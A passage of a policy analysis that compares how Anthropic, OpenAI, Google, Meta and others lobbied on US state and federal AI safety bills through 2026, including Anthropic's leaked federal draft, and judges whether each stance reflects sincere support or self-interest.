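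Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei classed it as a transparency law in his June essay. In December he called it the strongest AI safety law in the country and said Anthropic had played a key part in getting it passed. He also said SB 53 had made it possible for Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Supporting stricter versions of an existing law is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing the first mild one. However, this account of Anthropic's role is Amodei's own.

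OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more clearly over another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was backing the bill, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. OpenAI said the bill would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, even though the liability shield would have benefited Anthropic commercially too.

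### Federal preemption

A developer can also avoid state laws by persuading Congress to forbid them. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google asked for federal preemption too. That May, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic publicly opposed it, and the Senate removed it from the bill.

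A company could sincerely want a single national rule, since the dangers from a frontier model don't stop at a state border, but the ban didn't include one. OpenAI's conduct is particularly hard to reconcile with its earlier requests. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that regulation should be federal. In May 2025, two years after proposing licensing, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a powerful model would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind about licensing, but if so, OpenAI preferred federal law to state law without wanting it to be equally strict.

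Amodei says that Anthropic spent most of its policy effort in 2025 and 2026 on defence, including against several later attempts at preemption, and that most of this work was private. Anthropic's public opposition to the ten-year ban supports his account.

### What the developers ask for now

In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for a binding law. As Amodei summarises it, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers, from cyberattacks to automated AI research. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model or deter its release, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft, hire people to attack their own systems, and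 report serious incidents promptly.

In November, Amodei set out five principles that go further:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally.
2. Independent testers and auditors check advanced models.
3. Every developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. Waiting periods limit how quickly developers can use AI to build better AI.
5. Developers hold back models that aren't safe enough, and the government can make them do so.

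He would let states go further than federal law "in most areas", according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. He also wants to keep ordinary liability for negligence, so that a developer couldn't defend itself in court just by showing that it had obeyed the new law. SB 3444 would have done the opposite. Keeping that liability is also one of the more expensive parts of the proposal for Anthropic, which would pay to comply without gaining any protection from lawsuits.

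OpenAI's latest position is less specific. In September, Altman welcomed "consistent" federal requirements, which could mean either a minimum that every state has to meet or a single rule that replaces state laws. OpenAI has asked for the second before. At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis has agreed to pacing and suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. It isn't clear whether that body could stop a release. Neither company has yet accepted anything as costly as Amodei's fourth and fifth principles.

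### The leaked federal draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), three people with knowledge of the effort had described it. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page document doesn't name Anthropic, but the company soon confirmed that it was the source.

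Parts of the draft are quite demanding. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, severely criticizes the draft but praises its rules on security and on models that escape control.

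The main dispute was over how the government could stop a model. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department could not order a halt itself and would have to convince a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for 45 days at first.

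| | Amodei's summary in June | The leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Dangers that justify blocking | Cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control |
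| Required level of risk | "Unacceptable" | Foreseeable, imminent and above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Who blocks a model | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published in an early version in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says that the bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group already thought this too weak. By October, several advocates considered Anthropic's draft even weaker.

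One reason was that the draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators and let developers pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. That would also make blocking harder. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source inside the company. If a developer hired a lenient evaluator, the Commerce Department might have little to show the court.

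The court could not give special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. If judges took an "imminent" disaster to mean one that was more likely than not, they would have to allow a model with a 20 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, but could stop one with a 60 percent chance of killing 60.

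The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's favourite comparison, the regulation of aircraft. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before the Federal Aviation Administration will certify it. Under the draft, a developer could release its model unless the government proved it was dangerous.

### What the draft did to state laws

The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which make up most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States would have kept their laws on, for example, children, privacy and civil rights. Hashim says the FRONTIER Act treats state laws similarly, but that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He and Calvin therefore argue that the draft could have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under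 existing law.

Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model, so strengthening the federal rules would have required another act of Congress. This is strange because the chief executive of the company that proposed them complains that Congress is too slow for AI.

### How Anthropic explained it

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only translated the June proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices. It left out newer ideas, such as pacing, which the company hadn't yet worked out how to write into law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Anthropic had always wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. Cimino promised to revise the draft to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators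 and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Cimino said the blocking power was substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but the bar couldn't be so high that nobody ever used it. He compared the procedure to the emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while some AI disasters would be permanent, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

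Cimino defended the casualty threshold by saying Anthropic had copied it from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. But California uses its threshold to define the catastrophes developers must plan for and report on. A high threshold does much more damage when it limits the power to stop a model.

He also said that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. If so, it would not have prevented an order like the one that took Fable offline in June. That order gives Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone. Both fears are reasonable, but the draft addressed the first much more thoroughly.

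In the December post, Amodei replied to a safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. According to 凤凰网, he said that congressional offices had asked to see the June proposal in legislative form, and that he had told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the company had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the wording on federal preemption was too broad.

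He then admitted that he had not read the draft. He said it was never a major effort to pass a bill, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, and spent weeks discussing it with members of Congress.

The state of the document supports part of this, since Rijo found an empty findings section, three alternative titles, and blanks where penalties should be. But an unfinished draft can still influence a law, because legislators borrow language from drafts. Other companies also usually bargain a proposal down, so an opening offer tends to be stronger than the result. Because Amodei hadn't read the draft, it is less likely that he was personally deceiving anyone, but his essays are also an unreliable guide to what Anthropic's lobbyists give Congress.

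He then overstated his case by saying that there was no difference between what Anthropic had published and what it had advocated in private. He wrote in his June essay that the government would authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft let them certify themselves. This gap is larger than an imprecise clause about state laws, and it isn't one of the two mistakes he admitted.

His more interesting argument for involving courts was that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a rigorous procedure and may become lax, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge is often stricter in practice. This is plausible, and a company that had been through June's export order might well believe it. But it is an argument for court review in general. Congress could let an agency block a model immediately and have a court review the order within days, so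 the agency would still have to justify its decision but the model wouldn't be available in the meantime.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive, and the criticism seems to have had some effect. The November principles treat federal law mainly as a minimum. In December, Amodei promised that Anthropic would judge state and federal bills by how well they matched those principles, then support them or propose amendments. He was unsure whether the company would write another bill. Its response to the next serious bill will therefore be better evidence of its position than another essay.

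### Election spending

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, starting with $20 million in February 2026. The group supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards, and it opposes preemption unless Congress passes strong federal rules. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Amodei says this spending is meant to counter Leading the Future, the main political committee on the other side.

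The political committee Leading the Future began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave together with his wife, Anna. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity also contributed. The committee wants a single national framework and opposes state laws it considers burdensome. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Meta also set up political committees, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into state races.

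Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI as a company wants. But OpenAI is in an awkward position when it welcomes safety legislation while its president funds a campaign against people who write it. Anthropic's gift is easier to attribute because it came from the company. It was a small financial sacrifice, about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though it made the company some powerful enemies. Public First Action also supports chip export controls, which help Anthropic commercially. The donation is good evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, but it doesn't show how strict the company wants it to be.

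### The record on each bill

Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban and to the Illinois liability shield is the clearest evidence of sincere support for regulation, because both measures would have saved it money or reduced its risk. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is similar evidence, though he did much less work on the bill than Amodei did. Google, Meta and Microsoft tried to block state laws without any federal replacement, and OpenAI supported the liability shield. These positions are most consistent with self-interest.

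Most of the other cases fit both explanations. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 reduced its own exposure but may also have been an honest attempt to make the bill pass. Anthropic's leaked draft would have imposed real duties on every frontier developer, but the parts that could take a product off the market were the weakest, as one would expect from a company protecting itself. I count the draft as moderate evidence of self-interest, and Anthropic's promise to revise it as only slight evidence the other way until it publishes the revision.

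| Developer | Bill | Public position | Changes sought | Outcome | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | For regulation in general | Not to class general models as high-risk | Separate duties for general models | Both |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended, then cautious support | No new agency, less enforcement before harm | Amended, then vetoed | Both |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed | Federal action instead | Vetoed | Mostly self-interest |
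| Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed | Meta wanted less responsibility for altered open models | Vetoed | Mostly self-interest |
| xAI (Musk) | SB 1047 | Supported | None known | Vetoed | Sincere support |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed | A stronger text, by Amodei's account | Passed without audits | Both |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Wanted it to match other rules | Credit for European or federal commitments | Partly granted | Both |
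| Anthropic | RAISE Act | Critical, then supportive | Narrower scope, lower fines | Became a transparency law | Both |
| Anthropic | SB 315 | Supported | Stronger rules than SB 53, by Amodei's account | Passed | Sincere support, if he is right |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state laws | Opposed | A federal transparency standard | Senate removed it | Sincere support |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft | Ten-year ban on state laws | Lobbied for it through industry representatives | No state AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it | Self-interest |
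| Anthropic | Its own federal draft | For binding law | Blocking only through a court, broad preemption | Company promised to revise it | Both, leaning to self-interest |
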